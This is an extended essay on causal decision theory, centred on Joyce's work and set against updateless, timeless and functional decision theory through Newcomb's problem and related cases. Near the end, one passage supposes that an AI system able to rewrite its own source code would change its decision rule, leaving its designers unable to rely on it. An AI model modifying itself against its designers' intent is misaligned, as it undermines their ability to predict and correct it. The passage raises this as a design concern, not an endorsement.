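# James M. Joyce's causal decision theory and the case for timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

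## Newcomb's problem and Joyce's causal decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that she should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability, where an outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she should choose the act expected to cause the best results. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done.

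James M. Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defended CDT in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). The rival theories came from outside academic philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, on which an agent picks the response to her observations that is best as judged before she makes them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in 2010 with timeless decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of a computation that she and her predictors share. He and his colleague Nate Soares then wrote *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes FDT, on which an agent asks which output of her decision function would give the best outcome. On all three theories, an agent should sometimes act in light of what others have predicted about her, even when the act comes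 too late to affect the prediction, whereas Joyce holds that only what an act would bring about counts in its favour.

### The problem and its numbers

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle on which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already studied her and left. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The agent knows all this.

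| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she cares only about money, so that dollars can stand for utility. Joyce credits the evidential way of valuing an act A to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world, u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S conditional on A, which is how likely the agent would think S on learning that she does A. Learning that she one-boxes would make her 99% confident of a full box. Learning that she two-boxes would make her 99% confident of an empty one. So:

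- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares give the one-boxing figure as $999,000, but their inputs yield $990,000.) If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher news value at any accuracy above 50.05%.

The causal formula, which Joyce names after the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, looks almost the same:

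U(A) = Σ P(S \ A) · u(A, S)

The backslash marks a different probability, one meant to track how far the agent thinks A would causally promote S. Nothing she does now promotes a full box or an empty one, so the probability that the box is full is some number p whichever act she is considering:

- One box: $1,000,000p
- Both boxes: $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. An agent who knows she will take both should set p at about 0.01. She then expects about $11,000, and thinks she would have got about $10,000 by taking one box. She and the evidential theorist agree about how rich she is likely to be, but she denies that leaving the $1,000 behind would make her any richer.

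### The dominance argument

The case for two-boxing does not need the formula. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some, where the act does not influence the state. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The opaque box is already full or already empty.
2. Nothing the agent does now has any causal influence on which.
3. If it is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000.
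4. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing.
5. If one act does better than another in every state, and the choice has no causal influence on the state, the agent should prefer that act.
6. So she should take both boxes.

Both sides accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether a lack of causal influence is enough to justify the comparison. Some independence condition is needed. Consider a student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, that either way she will have more fun if she does not study, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying, and each side thinks the other is making the same mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents the dispute as one about what "independent" should mean. Requiring the states to be causally independent of the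 acts gives CDT. Requiring probabilistic independence gives EDT, and the argument above then fails because the act is strong evidence about what is in the box.

Nozick had already supported the causal side by imagining that the agent has a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants her to do well. Whether the box holds a million dollars or nothing, the friend will hope the agent takes both boxes. The agent knows this without asking, so it is hard to see why she should choose differently when the friend is absent. One-boxers tend to reply that they are the ones who go home with the million. Joyce answers that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality.

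### The smoking lesion

A second case, the smoking lesion problem, did much to turn philosophers against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares take it from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer, while 1% of people without the lesion get cancer. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

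*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through a similar case with smaller numbers. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. She thinks cancer is 80% likely given that she smokes and 20% likely given that she does not. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of refraining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so on EDT she should refrain. On CDT the probability of cancer is the same, p, under both options. Smoking is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10p, so she should smoke. By refraining she would give up a pleasure to avoid evidence of cancer, without changing her chance of getting it. David Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), called this an irrational policy of "managing the news".

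Smoking really does cause cancer, which can confuse intuitions about the example, so Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) uses chewing gum instead. A gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, which gum helps prevent. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of those who abstain. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Someone who gives up gum because chewing is a bad sign therefore raises her own risk of death. Joyce opens his book with a joke that has the same structure. There is a gene for being a sucker, he says, and anyone who reads as far as page 3 has it. Stopping on page 2 would be the "auspicious" act, a sign of good things. Turning the page is the "efficacious" act, because it can't change whether the reader has the gene, and the book is fun.

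The argument for CDT then relies on an analogy. In both problems, something outside the agent's control has already settled whether she gets the large prize, and she controls only whether she takes a sure $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper brought CDT into print, held that the two problems have the same structure. If so, a consistent agent either two-boxes and smokes or one-boxes and refrains. Refraining looks silly, so the analogy favors two-boxing. Nozick, a two-boxer, was more careful than many later writers. He asked one-boxers to explain how such cases differ, but added that their failure to do so would not settle the matter, because two-boxers would still have to explain why one case seems clear and the other does not. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the cases do differ, and want an agent who one-boxes and smokes.

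Evidential theorists have their own reply, the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits it. This seems right for agents who know their own desires and act on them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* records objections from Lewis and others that some agents do not. The same reasoning also favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so it can't be used to defend both smoking and one-boxing.

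In 1999, Joyce described a broad but not universal consensus that CDT gets these cases right. That consensus has since weakened. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes several contemporary philosophers as leaning towards evidential decision theory.

### From Gibbard and Harper to Joyce

To say that an agent should attend to what her act would cause is one thing, and to say what number P(S \ A) is supposed to be is another. Stalnaker made the first proposal in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper developed it. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* they start from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. The answers are counterfactual conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, O would happen", written A □→ O. Expected utility is then a sum over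 outcomes, with the utility of each multiplied by the probability that it would follow if the agent did the act:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · u(O)

In Newcomb's problem, the probability of "if I took one box, I would find a million in it" equals the probability that the million is there.

The formula works as long as there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that it can fail badly when there isn't. Suppose someone offers a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, so each gets probability zero. The formula therefore gives the bet a value of zero, and the agent may accept it.

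Lewis avoided this by moving the causal information into the states. His states are "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Such a hypothesis can specify chances, for instance that the coin would have an even chance of heads. The agent weights each act's value under a hypothesis K by her ordinary, unconditional probability for K:

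U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

The unconditional sum gives the right answer only if the states are chosen correctly. Suppose someone describes Newcomb's problem using the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. The sum is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, which are the same values EDT gives, even though the formula was supposed to be causal. Lewis would not allow these states, because whether the predictor is right depends on what the agent does. Joyce calls this sensitivity to description partition dependence. He considered it a defect that all the existing formulations shared, and one that makes the theory hard to apply to real decisions.

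Joyce's own version uses a technique called imaging, which Lewis had introduced for other purposes. To suppose an act, the agent takes the probability she had given to each possible world where she does not do it and moves it to the nearest worlds where she does, with causal relations fixing what counts as near. Take an agent facing Newcomb's problem who is undecided, at 50% for each act. Her probabilities over the four possibilities are:

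| | Full | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| She takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

An evidential theorist who supposes one-boxing discards the bottom row and rescales the top, which makes a full box 99% likely. Joyce instead adds each number in the bottom row to the one above it, because if the agent takes both boxes and the opaque box is full, the nearest world where she takes only that box is one where it is still full. The chance of a full box is then 0.495 + 0.005, or 50%, and supposing two-boxing also gives 50%. The expected payoff is therefore $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. Gallow quotes Joyce as saying that to evaluate an act is to "ask what would happen were it to be done".

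Joyce also argued that these versions of CDT are in effect equivalent, and Lewis had earlier suggested that causal theorists differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. Gallow spells out the conditions under which the versions agree. Gibbard and Harper's sum equals Lewis's if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to, and outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Joyce's sum equals Lewis's if there is at least always a fact about the chances, the probabilities of nearby worlds match those chances, and the agent has no illicit foreknowledge. Newcomb's problem as usually told meets these conditions, so a critic who dislikes two-boxing cannot avoid it by choosing another of these versions.

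### A theorem for both sides

The larger aim of the book was to give CDT a good representation theorem. Joyce thought CDT gave the right answers but was theoretically "something of a mess" without one. To prove such a theorem, a theorist lays down conditions on an agent's preferences, such as transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). The theorist then shows that any agent who meets the conditions has exactly the preferences of someone maximising expected utility, given some probability function and some utility function. In the chapter *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce maintains that no decision theory is complete without a representation theorem, since it turns the global instruction to maximise expected utility into constraints on particular beliefs and desires. The mathematician Ethan Bolker had proved an elegant theorem for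 Jeffrey's EDT. Others had offered results for CDT, but Joyce found none fully acceptable.

His solution was to prove a single theorem for both theories, and the idea that makes it possible is supposition. There are two ways to suppose that something is so. Schwarz's example is the hypothesis that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who adds this to what she already believes, including that Hitler never used such weapons, will infer that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. This is indicative supposition. Someone who asks what would have happened if Germany had built them will probably conclude that Hitler would have used them. This is subjunctive supposition. Joyce writes P(S ‖ A) for the probability of S on the supposition of A, leaves open which kind is meant, and defines value under a supposition:

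V(X ‖ A) = Σ [P(S & X ‖ A) / P(X ‖ A)] · u(A, S)

V(X ‖ A) measures how good it would be to learn X, on the supposition that the agent does A. A rational agent picks the act for which V(A ‖ A) is highest. This value is given by Jeffrey's equation if the supposition is read indicatively, and by Stalnaker's if it is read causally. Joyce can therefore defend CDT and still write that "all value is a kind of news value". On his account, evidential and causal decision theorists value prospects in the same way but disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should judge her acts.

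Joyce proved that if an agent's preferences and her judgements of likelihood under each supposition satisfy his axioms, she can be described as maximising expected utility of this general form. A theorem of this kind cannot show that rationality requires its axioms, and it does not guarantee that the probabilities it assigns to the agent are her actual beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone muddled about betting, whose preferences look like those of a person 60% confident of heads when her evidence has left her 40% confident. The theorem also does not settle Newcomb's problem, because an agent can satisfy the axioms and take either one box or two.

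Joyce's theorem removes a formal advantage that EDT had over CDT, and he expected it to leave no purely formal reason for preferring either theory. He prefers CDT for a philosophical reason, which he gives in the chapter *Causal Decision Theory* (1999), that rational agents act to bring about good results "even when doing so might betoken bad news". The mathematics does not require anyone to accept that view. The axioms also allow perspectives other than Joyce's two, and Yudkowsky and Soares use his theorem for a third.

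## Does ending up richer show that a choice was rational?

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Spelled out as an argument, the taunt runs:

1. One-boxers predictably leave with more money than two-boxers.
2. The predictor responds only to the choice it expects, whatever reasoning lies behind that choice.
3. If agents want only money, and some predictably end up poorer just because of the choice the predictor expects from them, then the poorer ones are choosing less rationally.
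4. So two-boxing is less rational than one-boxing.

Causal decision theorists generally grant the first two premises, though both need minor changes. Nozick described an agent who has enormous confidence in the predictor, but Preston Greene points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) that nothing follows about anyone's actual winnings unless that confidence is accurate. Nozick also had the predictor leave the box empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin, so the predictor was responding to how a person decides. Yudkowsky noticed this in 2010 and dropped the condition. The serious dispute is over the third premise.

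### Rachel and Irene

Joyce tells the story with a bank account in place of the opaque box. On a Monday, a rich psychologist stops someone on her way to the bank and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 into her account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to accept. Rachel accepts the bill and Irene refuses it. The psychologist predicted both choices correctly, so Irene gets $1,000,000 and Rachel gets $1,000.

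When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. She knew this, so she had good reason to think her account was empty and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks a causal decision theorist can and should say yes, but he writes that in wishing this, Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

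| | Accepts the $1,000 | Refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Irene (deposit made on Friday) | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rachel (no deposit) | $1,000 | $0 |

Each woman could choose only between the two sums in her own row, and Irene took the smaller sum while Rachel took the larger. Irene ended up $999,000 richer than Rachel because the deposit gave her $1,000,000 more and refusing the bill left her with $1,000 less. Rachel envies the top row, but she would have taken the bill there too. On Joyce's view, the gap in wealth is real and predictable, but it reflects what the psychologist did on Friday.

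### Envying a choice

Yudkowsky quoted this exchange in a January 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, and rejected Joyce's moral. He thinks part of being rational is never ending up "envying someone else's mere choices". He allows that a rational person might envy someone's genes if some powerful being rewarded genes. But in Rachel's case his advice is "Just do the act you envy", because the predictor would have treated Irene the same way whatever reasoning led her to refuse. Her choice is therefore the only thing about her that matters, and Rachel was free to make it too.

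This is poor advice for Rachel on Monday, because her account is empty and she goes home with nothing if she refuses the bill. Acting like Irene would be worthwhile only if Rachel also had Irene's deposit. Yudkowsky can answer that, under this argument, the psychologist's prediction stays the same even if Rachel refuses, although the psychologist is in the problem because his predictions match what people do. So the two sides disagree about what Rachel should imagine when she considers refusing, and talk of envy does not settle that.

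Yudkowsky also gives a version with higher stakes, in which the agent's daughter has a disease that kills 90% of patients. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He asks whether the agent would still care about being "reasonable". The example makes two-boxing feel worse, but a causal theorist can reply that a parent should want both serums. Yudkowsky himself said the post was not a knockdown criticism of CDT.

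### What makes a problem fair

In his 2010 paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky addresses the charge that Newcomb's problem is unfair to causal theorists. He first quotes Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". He also quotes Joyce's Rachel and Irene passage again, and is puzzled that Joyce sees nothing wrong with a theory whose followers wish they chose differently.

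Yudkowsky concedes that some problems are unfair. Suppose a predictor puts a million dollars in box A only if it expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. An agent who takes box A after weighing the consequences finds it empty, because the predictor foresaw that she wouldn't choose alphabetically. Agents who do choose alphabetically end up richer, but nobody concludes from this that people should choose that way.

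Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if the payoffs depend on only one thing about the agent, which is what she chooses in a decision she actually faces at some point in the problem. Her genes, age and style of reasoning make no difference, so the chewing-gum problem, whose payoffs depend on the agent's genes, fails this test. In a narrower class of "action-determined" problems, the payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed, and no agent can systematically beat a causal decision theorist on these. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor responds to what the agent will choose, regardless of how she reaches that choice.

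Yudkowsky then describes an agent, Gloria, who works out what each kind of chooser receives and makes the choice that goes with the highest payoff. Nobody can systematically beat Gloria on decision-determined problems, but this is true by construction, as is the causal agent's success on action-determined problems. Yudkowsky says he has not shown CDT to be "irrational". To justify treating the wider class of decision-determined problems as the proper test, he argues that people do guess at one another's future choices and treat one another accordingly.

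Yudkowsky and Soares later replaced these terms with a looser one, "fair". They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They also rightly point out that "this problem rewards irrationality" is a fine explanation of alphabetising's occasional success, because everyone already knows that alphabetising works badly in most situations. A critic who says the same of one-boxing assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. But a one-boxer who calls the problem fair also assumes something, that an agent should be held responsible for what others predict she will do as well as for what she has done.

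Yudkowsky and Soares admit that fairness has no formal definition. They describe a game whose organiser keeps a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoffs depend only on what the player does, so the game seems to meet the informal definition. Yet Fiona always loses, while agents who follow CDT or EDT might win. They think Fiona's result in this game should be compared with a CDT agent's result in a game whose organiser punishes acting like a CDT agent. They do not know how to pair up games like this in general.

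They also report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because whether a loss counts also depends on intuition. Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He has a vague idea of a sense of "fair" in which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is "tailored to FDT". He notes that a causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

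### Who faces the same choice?

Rachel's defence was already familiar when Joyce wrote. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis says on behalf of two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". He prefers to say the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is there before anyone chooses.

Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must at least agree that a predictor could enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. He tries to construct a case that would force an evidential theorist to agree, in which a predictor announces that it will leave a million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, which makes it rational according to EDT. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If the options tie, neither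 is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so the options do not tie. Since every possibility leads to a contradiction, the case is impossible. An evidential one-boxer can therefore go on believing that foreseeable riches go to the rational, and Lewis can go on denying it. He regretfully called this a standoff.

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on a book by the evidential theorist Arif Ahmed, explains why the standoff is so hard to resolve. Comparing people's wealth helps us judge their rationality only if they face the same choice. Suppose the host of a dinner offers causal theorists a five-star menu and evidential theorists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better because they were offered better food, which is no evidence for or against their theory.

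One-boxers say that Newcomb's problem is different because the track record there shows which choice works. Schwarz answers with a bet from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. A winning bet pays more on the Red Sox and a losing bet loses less, so on EDT she should back the Red Sox whatever she hears, and she will lose 70 cents a game on average. On CDT she should back the Yankees, and she will gain 70 cents a game on average.

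Gibbard and Harper had also challenged evidential one-boxers with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees whether the million is there before deciding whether to take the thousand. In their example, a million people take part, 10,000 of them find a million dollars, and only 100 of those take the extra thousand. CDT and EDT agree that the agent should take the thousand, yet those who leave it are nearly always the rich ones. Ahmed responds that a fair comparison must hold the agent's information fixed, and that someone who sees an empty box cannot expect a million whatever she does. Schwarz objects that grouping cases this way already assumes EDT. Followers of FDT group them in yet another way, and leave the thousand even when they can see the million.

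| What "the same choice" requires | Richer in Newcomb's problem | Richer when the agent can see into both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The same contents in the boxes (Schwarz) | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The same information (Ahmed) | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The same set-up, whatever the agent sees (FDT) | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz prefers the top row because he thinks practical rationality is about making the best of the situation one is in. He admits that he has no argument for it that an opponent must accept, and he doubts that anyone has such an argument for the other rows. He concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments "always beg the question".

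In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to give two-boxers a positive account of how money bears on rationality. The paper is a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Over many rounds Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe first suggests comparing them over rounds in which the boxes have the same contents, which would always leave her $1,000 ahead. This test fails in a game with two doors, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to open. Whichever door Chloe favours, she will average $20 when the other door would have averaged $80 in the same rounds, so both choices are irrational by her test.

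Chloe ends up counting only the wealth that a choice creates, which is what she gets minus what the alternative would have brought her given the same predictions. In Newcomb's problem, an average of $101,000 is available to her each round, and she takes all of it. Erica has an average of $901,000 available and leaves $1,000 behind each round. In the door game each option wastes $60, so either is permissible.

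This is a reasonable way to judge an heir who invests an inheritance, but it runs into trouble in a game with two envelopes, which seems a more awkward case for causal theorists than Newcomb's problem. Envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, again right 90% of the time, expects the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. People who take X average $10, and people who take Y get $20. But people who take Y pass up an envelope that holds $90 on average, so they waste $70, while people who take X waste only $10. Chloe must therefore take X, even though it leaves her poorer on average. A version of CDT that Joyce endorsed in 2012, on which the agent deliberates until her options look equally good to her, does little better. She ends up 7/8 likely to take X, and averages $11.25. Rachel could say that nothing better than $1,000 was open to her, but someone who takes X has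 no such defense, because a sure $20 was available every time.

### Does functional decision theory earn the most?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim more broadly that followers of FDT achieve more utility than followers of either rival. In his review, Schwarz offers a case in which they seem to do worse. A man deciding whether to procreate knows that doing so would make his life miserable, though he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against procreating, his father might well have had no children, and the man would not exist. So on FDT he should procreate. A causal agent in his position reasons that he already exists, so he stays childless and has a much better life.

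In the comments, one defender of FDT objected in 2022 that the two agents face different payoffs, because the causal agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while the follower of FDT chooses between a miserable life and none. This is the same defence Rachel gives, and anyone who accepts it here can hardly deny it to Joyce. Another defender said that the story makes no sense, because the father's existence did not depend on his choice in the way the son's does, so a father who followed FDT would have stayed childless. Schwarz answered that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and asked to see FDT properly applied to the case. Applying it would require a rule for what else changes when one supposes that FDT gives different advice, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave that rule as an open problem.

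Schwarz also doubts that there is a single fact about who does better. Someone who has already received a blackmailer's demand for $1, and will be ruined if they refuse, does far better by paying. But people known to follow FDT receive fewer such demands. He allows that, in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. But an engineer could get many of the same benefits by designing an agent that follows causal decision theory, is too proud to pay blackmailers and cares what happens to others.

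In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill pursued this ambiguity and found that Yudkowsky and Soares move between claims about lifetime utility, average results if a dilemma is repeated, results in fair problems, and results in worlds other than the agent's own. The most common claim is that an agent who runs FDT will do best over her life. MacAskill takes this to be a claim about decision procedures, whereas CDT is a standard for judging acts. In chess, checkmate is what counts as winning, but players do well to follow advice such as keeping the queen back early on. Similarly, even if FDT is good advice, that would not make it a rival to CDT.

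MacAskill also does not think that FDT is always the best advice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill says it would depend on her circumstances. If she might carry a gene for cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. If he knew what was in the boxes and she did not, he would hope that she follows CDT. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she follows any other theory. He thinks the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rules of thumb.

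Abram Demski, a defender of updateless decision theory, proposed a more exact standard, which is expected utility by the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities she held before making any observations. MacAskill objected with the example of someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both avocado and hummus and found that she prefers hummus. Her prior still favours avocado, but she should obviously have hummus. Demski answered that the prior should judge policies, which are rules that say what to do for each observation one might make. Even by the old probabilities, "eat whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected utility than "always eat avocado". This answers the objection and makes the claim precise, but it repeats the trouble with Gloria, because updateless agents come out best by a measure that is what they maximise. MacAskill did not find the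 measure compelling.

The debate continues in posts that link to MacAskill's critique, including *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026).

### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene defends what he calls success-first decision theories, which tie rationality to how well a theory's followers can expect to do. His model is the drug trial, in which a researcher varies one thing and observes its effect on another. In Joyce's bank story, an experimenter could vary either the act or the decision theory people use. If she varies the act and holds the account balance fixed, people who take the bill always finish $1,000 ahead. If she varies the theory, starting before the prediction, those whose theory recommends refusing tend to finish with a million. Both experiments measure causal effects,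 so Greene thinks a one-boxer need not give up causal reasoning. The method also favours smoking in the smoking lesion problem, since neither the agent's theory nor her act affects the lesion.

Greene rejects the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, and a predictor who paid for irrationality as such would pose a different problem. Greene thinks two-boxers should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off. Greene excludes tests in which the payoffs refer to the agent's decision theory, much as Yudkowsky and Soares exclude unfair problems. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, their deaths don't count against the theory, just as a flu drug's poor results wouldn't count against the drug if someone had poisoned all the patients who took it.

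Greene's approach gives FDT less support than its defenders want. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect that prediction, and Greene says that such a case tests whatever produced the agent rather than her rationality. He also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test.

Greene tests theories because he thinks rationality should not be a handicap. In his view, once differences in goals, abilities, beliefs and luck are accounted for, the most rational people should tend to do best. Joyce can accept the results of the experiment without accepting this principle. Rachel agrees that she would have ended up richer if she had been the type of person who refuses, but she denies that refusing on Monday would have made her any richer. To persuade her, Greene needs the further claim that an act is rational whenever it comes from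 the most successful way of deciding.

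## Should one act as one would have committed to act?

Parfit's hitchhiker problem is a good test of the claim that Greene needs, because followers of EDT do as badly on it as followers of CDT. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver pulls up. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, but the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares name the problem after the philosopher Derek Parfit.

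Suppose she has reached the city. Paying would cost her $1,000, walking away would cost nothing, and neither act can put her back in the desert. On CDT she should walk away. EDT gives the same verdict, because she already knows she is safe, and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. But she can foresee all this while she is still in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave without her. If the driver misjudges honest people and liars equally often, the two dispositions are worth:

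- Disposed to pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Disposed to refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

The driver does not need to be nearly this perceptive. The disposition to pay is worth more at any accuracy above about 50.03%.

A follower of CDT who saw the problem coming would therefore want to precommit, which means binding herself in advance to an act that, by her own theory, she should not do when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it. A follower of FDT can do without commitments, which take foresight and often cost money.

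A causal theorist can resist that step because she judges acts by their effects. Binding herself in the desert to pay makes the driver take her to the city, whereas paying at the cash machine only makes her poorer. She can therefore approve of binding herself without approving of paying.

### Wanting a different decision rule

In 2010 Yudkowsky used precommitment to answer Nozick's question about how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion. Suppose that before the predictor examines her, a follower of CDT can irrevocably commit to taking one box. Her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box, so she should make it. But she would decline an offer to commit her to not smoking, or to not chewing gum in Yudkowsky's version, because no commitment can change whether she has the lesion or the gene. The two problems therefore differ even by a causal theorist's standards.

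EDT has the reverse problem, which Yudkowsky illustrates with Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns the subject $1,000,000, while the other produces a desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of those who choose chocolate, 90% drank the $1,000,000 soda, so according to EDT the subject should eat chocolate. But before drinking, she would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. Yudkowsky gave this problem and Newcomb's to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's. Three one-boxed, and all four chose vanilla. He admits that the sample is very small, but the result suggests that one-boxers do not always reason as EDT recommends.

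A causal theorist can reply that none of this shows CDT to be inconsistent. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected his desires to change, but a two-boxer's desires stay the same. She would always rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000, and she wants to commit early only because doing so influences the predictor. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply and proposes that the time of a decision should matter only if it changes what the agent gets. People who one-box on the spot get as much as people who committed beforehand. He concedes that this "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement", because a causal theorist cares whether a decision causes the payoff or is merely correlated with it.

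He therefore moves to a broader notion, reflective consistency. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if its followers would not wish to replace it with another. A two-boxer who wishes she were a one-boxer fails this test, but she may be unable to change her rule. An AI system that can rewrite its own source code could change its rule. If it followed CDT, cared only about money and expected to meet a perfect predictor, it would calculate that keeping its rule would bring $1,000 and that switching in advance to one-boxing would bring $1,000,000, so its designers could not count on it to keep following CDT. *updateless decision theory*, a wiki entry from the online forum LessWrong, adds that such self-modification is inherently risky.

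Yudkowsky treats a wish for a new decision rule as a sign of a defect in the old one only in fair problems. Someone about to meet a predictor who rewards people who choose options alphabetically would do well to become one of them, but that would not show a defect in their old rule. The argument therefore depends on which problems are fair, which is disputed.

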